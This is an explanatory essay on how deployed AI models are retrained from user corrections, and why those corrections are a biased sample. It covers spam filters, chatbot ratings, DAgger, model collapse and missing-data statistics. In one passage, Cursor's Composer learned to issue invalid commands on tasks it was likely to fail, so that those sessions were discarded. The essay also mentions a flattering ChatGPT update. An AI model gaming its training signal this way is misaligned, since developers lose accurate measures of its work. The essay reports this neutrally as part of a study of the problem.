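# How deployed AI models learn from human corrections, and why the corrections can be a biased sample

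## How a deployed model is corrected and retrained

Many AI models keep learning after release. The company that runs a model collects people's responses to its outputs, turns them into training examples and uses those to train the next version. Gmail already worked this way in 2007, and the makers of chatbots and coding assistants do it now, some several times a day. Each training example pairs a case with a label, which is either the answer the model should have given or a verdict on the answer it gave. An annotator is anyone whose judgement becomes a label, whether a paid labeller, an expert or a person clearing an inbox. A correction is a human judgement that replaces or disputes a specific output.

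A company learns from corrections about mistakes it could hardly find on its own. But the corrections come from a skewed sample of the model's work, because people see only part of what a model does and respond to only part of what they see. Often the model's own decisions determine which part. It is still unclear how far a model can go wrong by learning from such a sample, and how often deployed models do.

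### One turn of the loop

A mail filter is a simple example of the cycle. The filter sends each message to the inbox or the junk folder. When an advertisement for pills reaches the inbox, some users report it as spam. Far fewer open the junk folder and mark a wrongly blocked invoice as wanted. The provider stores every click as a label, trains a new version on the accumulated labels and uses it to filter the next day's mail, which leads to new mistakes and new clicks. Gmail still depends on user feedback, which Kumaran (2022) calls "key to this filtering process" in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*.

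In the retraining loop, a model acts on many cases, people see some of them, and some of those people respond. The responses become labels, and the company uses them to train and release a new version. Cases drop out at every step before training, and the loss is rarely random.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, can collect user reactions, retrain its model and release a new version in about five hours. The model, Composer, edits code on a programmer's instructions. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from sessions with the current version and converts users' reactions into scores. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, tests the result and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse.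 Speed matters because the training method estimates which changes would raise the score, and the estimate holds only for data from the version being trained, known as on-policy data. Once the weights have changed, Cursor needs reactions to the new version.

OpenAI moves more slowly, and released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after putting it into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps before each one. Staff train a candidate, test it on fixed sets of questions, have experts try it by hand and check its safety. Then a small share of users get the candidate while others keep the old model (an A/B test), and the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. User responses can therefore be used twice, first to train the new version and then to help decide whether to release it. A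 bias in who responds, and to what, can go unnoticed both times, as may have happened with the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025.

### What each kind of response records

A company has the most control over labels it commissions. Meta commissioned labels on a large scale for a chat model that plays characters invented by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model. Paid annotators answered set questions about a reply, such as whether it refused for no good reason, ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and rewrote poor ones. Because Meta chose the conversations, it could also shape the sample. At least 10% had to be openings, and no single character could supply more than 3%. But the annotators are not the people who wanted the answers, and in following a rulebook they may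 like replies that the users would not.

When a user changes an email drafted by a writing assistant before sending it, the edit provides three kinds of training data, as Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*. The final text is an example to imitate. The two versions together show a preference, since the user evidently liked the second better. The amount of change is a cost, measured by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The preference is the safest of the three to rely on, because a user may stop editing once the draft is good enough. A draft sent unchanged counts as an "empty edit" with a cost of zero, which is fair if the user read it carefully but rates the draft much too highly if the user was in a hurry.

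Accepting or rejecting a suggestion takes even less effort. Cursor's Tab model, which proposes the next change as a programmer types, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified version of the scoring in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model scores best by showing a suggestion only when *p* exceeds 0.25. Training with a more elaborate score of this kind produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. But when the model shows nothing, Cursor gets no feedback from the user on whether a suggestion would have been welcome.

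Thumbs and emoji record how a user felt about a whole reply, and few users give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the model's messages in Meta's general chatbot received a heart. The hearts were concentrated in friendly chat, recommendations and personal writing, and often came as a conversation was ending warmly. A model trained to predict them was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

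Companies also use behaviour that users don't intend as feedback. Cursor tracks whether an edit stays in the code and whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports "accepted and retained characters" separately from the acceptance rate, a useful distinction because a programmer can accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later. Behaviour covers many more cases than buttons do, but it is harder to interpret. A person may continue a conversation because they liked the reply or because it missed the point. Nie and colleagues tried five user signals, including hearts, written comments and whether the user replied within ten minutes. They ended up using only continuation and thumbs-up, and only to help select training examples.

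Finally, a decision made with a model's help may have an outcome, such as when a borrower repays or defaults. Unlike a thumbs-up, which is a matter of taste, an outcome is a matter of fact, but it exists only if the decision allowed it. The lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The same gap appears in search and advertising. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* notes that users cannot judge a document the search engine failed to retrieve or react to an advertisement they were never shown. Such feedback is called one-sided because it can reveal one kind of error but seldom or never the opposite kind.

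### Imitation, scores and reward models

A company can use these labels in two main ways. In supervised training, it gives the model a case with the right answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses scores based on human judgements. People cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then use its scores instead.

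Reward models are usually trained on pairs of replies. Nie and colleagues had annotators choose the better reply in each pair, then trained a model to give each reply a score, *r*. The predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), so equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' choices.

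Training on scores can teach a model what makes an output bad, which examples of good outputs cannot show explicitly. GitHub found this with the model that predicts a programmer's next edit in its Copilot assistant. GitHub first trained the model on finished code changes, which contained almost no cases where the right move was to leave the code alone, and it performed worse than an ordinary language model. Training on recordings of volunteers at work fixed much of that problem. GitHub then added reinforcement learning, with another language model scoring the suggestions against written criteria, so that the model could also learn from bad suggestions.

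A reward model also scores answers unlike any that people judged, and those scores are unreliable. The reward model trained on user traffic scored replies from Meta's twelfth version higher than those from the previous version 70.7% of the time, an unusually high win rate, yet the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model toward kinds of replies that the reward model scored unreliably, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

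### Error, disagreement and selection

Three different things can be wrong with a set of labels, and people often run them together under the name of noise.

Annotators sometimes make mistakes, as when a user selects a page of junk, presses "report spam" and accidentally includes a bank statement. Such errors are called label noise, and they are common. Cormack and Mojdeh put the typical error rate of users' spam labels at 5% or more in *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*. Cormack and Kołcz (2009) observed in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that the best filters have lower error rates than this, even when they learn from the same labels. Scattered mistakes don't all bias a filter in the same direction, so a filter that learns from thousands of labels can average them out.

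Some labeling errors follow a pattern. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats a label as the true answer plus three errors, one from the difficulty or ambiguity of the item, one from the annotator's lasting habits or gaps in knowledge, and one from temporary conditions such as tiredness. A tired annotator who gets an easy question wrong will probably get it right the next day, but one who lacks the medical knowledge to judge a claim about vitamin D will get it wrong both times.

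Cormack and Mojdeh showed how much the pattern of mistakes matters by training several personal spam filters on a commercial filter's verdicts, including its mistakes, with no human labels. The commercial filter let through 6.64% of spam. At the same rate of wrongly blocked mail, a filter trained with naive Bayes let through only 0.29%, while one trained with logistic regression let through 5.98%. The commercial filter's mistakes had the effect of random noise on naive Bayes, but logistic regression largely learned to repeat them.

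Annotators can also disagree without anyone being at fault, so a filter or chatbot that gives everyone the same answer will disappoint some people, however careful the labelling. For example, some of a shop's past customers want its newsletter, while others call it spam. Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, searched 2.7 million labelled Hotmail messages for near-identical copies on which the recipients disagreed. Such "gray mail" made up at least 8% of all messages when counting only mailings that between 20% and 80% of recipients called spam, and 21% when counting any disagreement, some of which must be mistakes. People also disagree about chatbot replies. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that over 30% of examples in two public preference datasets contain disagreement, and that plain error accounts for fewer than a quarter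 of those cases.

The third fault is selection bias, a systematic difference between the cases that receive a label and the cases the model has to handle. Suppose every user reports every pill advertisement, but no one opens the junk folder, where the filter puts an invoice from a new supplier each month. Every label is correct, but none of them is for a lost invoice. A second opinion on each label would catch mistakes, and a filter that adapts to each user would handle disagreements about newsletters, but neither would find the invoices, because they have no labels.

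### What to do with silence

Real junk folders come fairly close to this. In a 2025 survey by the email company ZeroBounce, reported by MediaPost, 14% of consumers said they never check the folder and another 25% said they check it a few times a year. Gmail deletes messages marked as spam after 30 days, according to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, so many users look too late to rescue a message. Rescues are rare. MarketingProfs' *Which Emails Get Rescued From Spam Folders* gives a rate of 0.17% across more than a billion messages in early 2013. The low rate could mean that filters seldom block wanted mail or that people seldom notice when they do.

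If the provider ignores the messages nobody clicked on and trains only on the clicks, the training set consists almost entirely of the filter's mistakes, with missed spam heavily over-represented and correctly sorted mail absent. Such one-sided feedback can badly impair simple learners that adjust only when someone points out an error, according to *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*. Leaving cases out can also create a loophole. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded session could never earn a bad score. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures.

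A mail provider can also treat a user's silence as approval. In the usual practice, as Cormack and Mojdeh describe it, messages that users leave alone "are assumed to be classified correctly". In *The War Against Spam*, an account of Google's own filter, the Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies enter the training data as good mail. They judged the problem worse in the junk folder, because so many users hardly ever look there. A legitimate invoice that is misfiled there and never opened is counted as confirmed spam, and the next version of the filter learns to block similar mail with more confidence. Google used rules of thumb to choose which uncorrected messages to trust as training data.

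Other developers interpret a lack of feedback in the opposite way. Han and colleagues labelled every chatbot reply without a heart as a zero. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, so the resulting reward model sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores. Filtering the data barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety score to limit the problem.

A provider can also ask users whether a message is spam instead of guessing. Hotmail polled over 200,000 volunteers a day. It picked one of each person's incoming messages at random, regardless of where the filter had meant to send it, and asked whether it was spam. Chang and colleagues, who used these labels for their study of gray mail, considered the sample a reasonable approximation of what Hotmail users received. But the sample left out a good deal of mail that Hotmail deleted on arrival, such as messages from senders on its blocklists,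 because volunteers never saw it.

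## Theory: why a deployed model needs fresh human examples

Deployed spam filters need new labels from people, even though collecting them can take as much work as Hotmail's daily poll of 200,000 volunteers. Training a filter once on a large, carefully labelled set of messages works only for a while, because the labels go out of date and never covered the situations that a model's own actions create. Letting the filter label its own new training data doesn't work for long either, because a model that learns mainly from its own outputs can drift away from what people wanted it to imitate.

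### The world changes

A model's knowledge stops when its training data ends, and its accuracy usually declines over time. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela and colleagues trained four standard kinds of model on data from healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later and later data. The models' quality declined with age in 91% of cases.

A company can detect some of this change without any human help. If a new phone comes out and people start sending different photographs, the company can see that this month's inputs differ from last month's. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, use the iPhone as an example of a product that altered the pictures people take and post. A change in the right answer is harder to notice when the inputs stay the same. Subscribers who wanted a shop's newsletter last year may now consider the same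 newsletter junk. The message itself doesn't show the change, and a filter trained on last year's labels will learn the wrong answer.

Some ageing models need people to correct them because the right answer depends on what people think, such as whether a message is unwanted or a chatbot's advice is useful. Other models can learn without these corrections. A weather model, for example, can learn from the next day's temperature.

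### Situations the model creates for itself

When a spam filter misfiles a message, the mistake doesn't change which message arrives next. But when a self-driving car steers slightly wrong, its view of the road a second later is different. Similarly, when a coding assistant edits the wrong file, it then has to work in a program that no competent programmer would have produced.

This is a problem for imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability *e* in the situations the expert met, and the task lasts *T* steps. If one mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, it may keep making mistakes until the end. A mistake at step *t* can then lead to up to *T* − *t* + 1 wrong actions, including the first, and adding up *e*(*T* − *t* + 1) over all steps gives about *eT*²/2. With an error rate of one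 in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the learner would make 0.1 mistakes on average if it always got straight back on course, but about five if it never did. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives *eT*² as the upper limit on how much worse than the expert the learner can do, and cites problems in which the gap does grow with the square of *T*.

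Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). In the first round, the expert performs the task and the learner trains on the recording. In each later round, the learner performs the task, the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. The extra cost is then at most about *ueT*, where *e* is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to this cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. If the expert cannot recover, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before.

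Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space. Training on more laps of expert driving didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to recover from the learner's mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A learner that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, because it had no examples of how to get free, and more expert data didn't help.

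The benefit was much smaller for reading handwritten words one letter at a time, because an earlier guess affects only a small part of the program's next input. DAgger got 85.5% of letters right, compared with 83.6% for ordinary training. A spam filter is probably closer to the handwriting case, and an assistant that works on its own for an hour is closer to the kart.

DAgger also requires the expert to label every situation the learner visits, including those where the learner is doing well and those where it is making mistakes that are hard to notice. Deployed products rarely meet this condition. Users label the situations in which they choose to step in, so the chance that a situation receives a label (its propensity) depends on what happened there.

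### What it means when nobody steps in

Labelling everything is hard even for willing experts. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021) that drivers tend to respond late and then overcorrect when their suggestions have no effect on the car. A more natural approach is to let a person watch, take over when something goes wrong and then hand back control.

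HG-DAgger, the simplest way to learn from such interventions, uses only the stretches when the person was in control. Spencer and colleagues show with a counterexample that a learner can copy those recoveries perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. For example, it might learn to swerve away from a wall without learning to keep its distance from walls. Their method, EIL, also learns from the time when the person did nothing. It treats the driving as good enough until shortly before a takeover and the last few steps as bad, and it copies what the person did next. They tested both methods on a one-tenth-scale car with a human supervisor. HG-DAgger needed fewer expert samples to get round a corner without a collision (223, against 311 for EIL), but its car weaved, with steering roughly 60% jerkier.

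Treating silence as approval helped in that experiment because the supervisor had been trained to intervene consistently. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, expect most supervisors to be less reliable, because some are distracted and others come to trust the model and wait to see whether it will recover by itself. To imitate growing trust, they had supervisors of a simulated car tolerate larger errors as its driving improved. On a four-lane highway, the car trained with EIL, which counts silence as approval, crashed or left the road in every test run, compared with 85% of runs for HG-DAgger, which ignores silence. EIL did slightly better than HG-DAgger at a roundabout. Zhu and colleagues reduced the failure rate on the highway to 34% by asking the supervisor afterwards to rate, on a four-point scale, how late each takeover had been.

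Since part of the delay was deliberate, these results don't measure how much trust slows people down in practice, but they do show the damage that delay causes. A person who grabs the wheel just before the car hits a tree teaches it to avoid trees, but not to stay on the road. In a separate test with a simulated humanoid, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on three equally large sets of interventions. The learner earned an average reward of 4,165 from prompt interventions and 3,343 from the most delayed ones.

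There is also evidence that people respond to stalled progress rather than to individual mistakes. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot over 24 runs. The robot's current action was about equally good whether or not people took over, but when they did, progress had stalled over the previous steps. So people may ignore a bad action if the robot seems to be making progress, and correct a reasonable one after a long delay. Eight people is a small group, but tests with a simulated supervisor that reacted to stalled progress ranked six training methods in the same order as tests with real people, while tests with one that reacted to single bad actions did not.

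The corrections were often mediocre. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared them with the fully trained robot's choices and estimated that the robot's were at least as good. They think the people and the robot had often settled on different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. They therefore treat a correction as a hint about what to try, not as the right answer. By contrast, *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) assumes that the expert always knows the best action, and on that basis extends each correction to situations the robot is likely to reach next.

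Interventions are still valuable, because they show where the difficulties are. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), people tended to take over when a robot had trouble entering a bottleneck in the task, and to hand back control once it was through. But to learn anything from the times when people don't intervene, a developer needs a model of why they held back. According to *MILE* (2025), earlier methods that used non-intervention had no such model. *MILE* adds one. This seems like the right approach, though a model of why robot supervisors wait may not transfer to email users who ignore their junk folder.

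### Reward models go stale

Reward models have a similar problem, because training moves a chatbot's replies steadily away from the ones that people judged.

Developers have known for years that training needs fresh human feedback. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games from human preferences. Zhu and colleagues report that each program took over 5,500 labels, and that people had to keep supplying them because the comparisons needed to show the program's current behaviour. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated both its reward model and its chatbot about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2 (2023), and warned that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade unless it is trained on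 replies from the latest chatbot.

More recent systems still need fresh human judgements, as Cursor's five-hour cycle and the disappointing twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot show. A company can collect fewer of them by having another language model score outputs, as GitHub does for its edit suggestions. This model can score any new output immediately, but it misses the same kinds of error in every round. It also lacks information about what a particular user was trying to do, which user feedback can add.

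### Models trained on their own outputs

When human labels are expensive, developers have an incentive to use the model's own outputs as labels. A mail provider does this whenever it counts a message the user left in place as correctly sorted, because that label is the filter's own decision.

In the extreme case, a model learns only from the previous version's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the result model collapse. Rare cases disappear from the model's output first, and eventually the output varies little and barely resembles the original data.

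Chance alone can cause this. Suppose one message in a thousand is an invoice from a foreign supplier, and each new model learns from 1,000 messages generated by the last one. The probability that a batch contains no such invoice is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A model that faithfully reproduces its training data will then never generate one, and neither will any of its successors. Other kinds of message disappear in the same way until only one kind is left. Real models also add errors, because they can't represent the data exactly and the training procedure is imperfect.

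Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They had each version generate a new dataset as large as the original and trained the next version on it. When they kept none of the original text, the models became clearly worse at predicting real text, though they still learned part of the task. The models degraded only slightly when each round's training data included a random 10% of the original text.

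Companies have little reason to discard their original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data in each round with adding to it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse when new data replaced the old, but their error stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested keeping the original data more than keeping human data. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

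The simplest case is linear regression in which each model labels the examples used to fit the next. If each batch replaces the one before, the squared error after *n* rounds is *n* times the first model's, because each round adds its own noise. If the batches accumulate, the *i*th makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so it adds only 1/*i*² as much squared error as the first. The total error is then the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², a sum that never exceeds about 1.64. After ten rounds, the multiplier is 10 with replacement and 1.55 with accumulation.

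Keeping the original data can stop errors from growing without limit, but it doesn't make the model's own labels a substitute for new human ones. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter definition of collapse, which is doing much worse than the model would have done with the same amount of natural data. For example, in a regression with 100 input variables, 1,000 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the first model has an error of about 0.11. After ten rounds, with nine batches of model-labelled examples added to the original data, the error is 0.17. If those nine batches had been natural data too, it would have fallen to about 0.01. Keeping the original data also doesn't help when the world changes, because that data records how things used to be.

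Later work has narrowed down when accumulation is safe. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that, under standard smoothness conditions, a model can stay close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs cases outside those conditions in which the first model is excellent but the next has a substantial chance of being bad, even with all the original data still in the training set. These cases are artificial, but they show that accumulation is not always enough. The analysis assumes that nobody corrects the models, and the paper cites other work in which even a little feedback about the truth greatly reduces the risk.

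The amount of fresh data matters too. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, when they receive some new real data in every round. When only 10% of the data was fresh, errors built up and the output drifted steadily away from the target. Biased selection of examples can also speed up collapse, according to a finding cited in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026). However, *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that most research has concentrated on models that receive no real data after the start. Companies don't usually retrain a product that way.

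### How many human labels are enough

Taori and Hashimoto analyse a more realistic loop. In each round, people label *m* new examples, the current model labels another *k*, and all of them join the training set. The concern is a systematic bias, such as tagging too many women in photographs of hospital staff as nurses. Suppose a trained model's bias always exceeds that of its training data by at most *δ*. The new human labels counteract the bias in the training set, which keeps it from growing by *δ* every round.

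To see where this settles, let *B* be the excess bias in the training set once it has stopped changing. The model's bias is then *B* + *δ*. In the next batch, the *k* model-labelled examples carry that bias and the *m* human-labelled ones carry none, so the batch average is *k*(*B* + *δ*)/(*m* + *k*). If the training set is to stay as it is, this average must equal *B*, which gives *B* = (*k*/*m*)*δ*. Adding the model's own *δ* gives a total of

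((*m* + *k*)/*m*) × *δ*.

With 1,000 human labels and 4,000 model labels per round, the bias can reach at most five times *δ*, however many rounds there are. If *δ* is 2 percentage points, the training set's excess bias settles at 8 points and the model's at 10. The limit is twice *δ* with equal numbers of human and model labels, and there is no limit without human labels.

The size of *δ* depends a good deal on how the model chooses its answers. Suppose two thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always chooses the likelier label will label every woman a nurse. This is the most accurate policy and also the most biased. If the model instead assigns the label "nurse" two thirds of the time, it will make more mistakes but preserve the proportions.

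Taori and Hashimoto's experiments mostly fit the theory. They trained an image classifier on a dataset in which half the pictures were of dogs, and had it label 80% of the new pictures in each round. After about 90 rounds, its share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 points. Its accuracy had improved by 1.6 points because of the additional data. A company could easily see this loop as a success.

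Gender labels shifted much further. In the activities examined, 70% of the people in the original data were women, but the first model labelled 90% as female. That makes *δ* about 20 points, and five times that is 100, so the theorem provides no useful limit. After 16 rounds the model labelled 97% as female. Even when people labelled half of each new batch, the figure reached 95%. Activities that started with a male majority shifted just as quickly toward male labels.

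The third experiment used 1,000 human and 4,000 model examples per round, with GPT-2, an early language model, completing sentences. When the model chose words partly at random, the average number of quotation marks per completion (a sign of repetitive text) rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the most probable wording, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, while the human text averaged 0.1. The beam search increase exceeded the theorem's limit, which is about 1.9 times the starting error after 12 rounds for a loop that began with 20,000 human examples. Beam search breaks the theorem's assumption that a model stays about as close to each new training set as it was to the first. Shumailov and colleagues also generated their text with beam search, which may have made their collapse worse.

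Training GPT-2 far longer than usual on the same data brought the quotation marks down to 0.8, but the text became less coherent, and the memorised share of it rose from 11% to 25%. Another option is to keep the model's outputs out of the training data. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers put a hidden statistical mark in their machine translations so that they could recognise the translations later and avoid training on them.

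The formula also assumes that the human-labelled examples are drawn at random from the cases the model handles, and that the human answers don't change over time. Corrections are seldom a random sample. For wanted messages in junk folders that nobody opens, *m* is zero, so the formula sets no limit on how biased the filter can become.

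## Theory: why more corrections do not cure a biased sample

Suppose a mail filter handles 10,000 messages, of which 2,000 are spam. It lets 400 spam messages into the inbox and sends 300 good messages to the junk folder. Users report 30% of the spam that reaches their inbox but rescue only 2% of the good mail in the junk folder, so the provider receives 120 reports and 6 rescues. About 95% of these corrections push the filter toward blocking more mail, although only 57% of its errors (400 of 700) are missed spam.

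With ten times as many users, the provider would receive 1,200 reports and 60 rescues, and the share would still be 95%. The extra data would only make the wrong figure look more certain. An analyst who treated the corrections as a random sample of the filter's errors would calculate a margin of error of about 4 points with 126 corrections and about 1 point with 1,260, but the true share is 38 points away in both cases.

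Counting silence as approval adds the rest of the mail to the training data, but with many wrong labels. Of the 300 good messages in the junk folder, 294 are labelled as spam, and of the 400 spam messages in the inbox, 280 are labelled as good. The training set then contains 2,014 messages labelled as spam (1,600 that the filter caught, 120 that users reported and the 294 good ones). This is close to the true total of 2,000, so a provider that checked only the overall spam rate would see nothing wrong.

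### Size and selection

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an average taken over part of a population:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the share of the population in the sample, *σ* is the standard deviation of the answers, and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's answer and whether they are in the sample. In a random sample, *ρ* is close to zero and gets closer as the population grows. In a self-selected sample, it need not shrink. If the number of users grows tenfold, corrections and messages do too, so *f* and the error stay the same.

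Even a tiny correlation can cause a large error. From a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a *ρ* of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters (about 2.3 million people) answered a survey with that correlation, the error would be about 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 people would be just as accurate. Meng warns that when a sample is biased, more data makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

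*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* gives an example from 2021, comparing two surveys of covid vaccination in India with official records. The larger survey, with a median sample of 25,000, was off by 37% on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14%.

A provider can reduce the error by getting a larger share of its users to respond, as long as the new respondents don't make *ρ* worse. Having more users doesn't help if the same share responds.

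### How labels go missing

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. The central term, missing at random, comes from a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) found that even textbooks defined the term ambiguously. For the mail filter, let *Y* be the right answer for a message, *X* everything the provider has recorded about it, and *R* = 1 if the message has a label.

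Labels are missing completely at random if every message has the same chance of being labeled, whatever *X* and *Y* are. Hotmail's daily poll came close to this for the mail its volunteers could see.

Labels are missing at random if a message's chance of having one depends only on what the provider has recorded, so that P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1 | *X*). The name is misleading because this chance can vary a great deal between messages. Suppose a provider asks about 10% of English messages and 1% of French ones, chosen at random within each language. French labels are scarce, but the French messages that have them are typical of French messages overall. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) describes the condition as one where all the causes of missingness are "fully observed".

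Labels are missing not at random if, after accounting for *X*, the chance that a label is missing still depends on the right answer or on an unrecorded cause connected with it. For example, users report 30% of the spam in their inbox and almost none of the good mail, even when a spam message and a good one look alike to the filter.

*Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) notes that a provider can't find out which situation it is in by studying its own records. The 120 spam reports could come from 400 spam messages with a reporting rate of 30%, from 1,200 with a rate of 10%, or from 120 that were all reported. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) gives a more elaborate example, in which values are missing not at random but the recorded data have exactly the same distribution as if they were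 missing completely at random. In one version, a hidden value is positive in three quarters of a group of incomplete records, but the standard analysis would estimate that it is positive in half.

An analyst who fills in missing values by assuming they are missing completely at random cannot then use the completed data to test that assumption. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) explains that the completed data will always fit the assumption, because the analyst used it to fill in the values.

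### What an average rating measures

Chatbot ratings are a simple case of labels missing not at random. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 800 of them are good. If users rate 1% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, they give 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. Only 29% of the ratings (8/28) are positive, even though 80% of the answers are good. The average rating estimates E[*Y* | *R* = 1], the average quality of the answers that users rated, instead of E[*Y*], the average quality of all answers.

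Companies often care more about whether a new version is better than the old one, but the bias doesn't cancel out in that comparison either. If the share of good answers rose from 80% to 90%, the average rating would rise from 29% to 47%, nearly twice the real improvement. If quality stayed the same but users got tired of complaining and rated only 5% of bad answers, the average would still rise to 44%.

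### When selection does no harm

Selection can bias an average without biasing a model's predictions. In the poll of English and French mail, the overall spam rate among labelled messages mostly reflects English mail. But a filter that uses language as an input can still learn the right relation for each language, though less precisely for French. More generally, if labelling depends only on inputs the model uses, then P(*Y* | *X*, *R* = 1) = P(*Y* | *X*), so the model can learn from the labelled cases how to predict the unlabelled ones.

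This also requires labels for every kind of mail, since a model can only guess about kinds for which it has none. The model also has to be flexible enough to fit the true relation. A straight line fitted to a curve will follow the part of the curve with the most points, so a model that is too simple will be most accurate where labels are common.

User corrections violate all of these conditions. Whether someone moves an invoice out of spam depends on whether they were expecting it, which the filter has no data on, and people seldom label a message that is already in the right folder. Some kinds of mail get no labels because nobody looks at it. Large models can fit very complicated relations, but they still have to learn them from limited data, and they will fit them worst where labels are rare.

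Poor coverage can harm a model even when there are no hidden causes. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, simulated a hospital that tests a quarter of its patients and chooses them using only recorded characteristics. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A model trained only on tested patients had a median AUC of 0.815, the best of the practical methods they compared. But they also varied how patients' characteristics related to illness, and in the worst case the model's AUC fell to 0.623, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

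### Decisions that hide their own outcomes

In many settings the gap comes from an earlier decision, as with a lender's rejected applicants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where the court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge released them.

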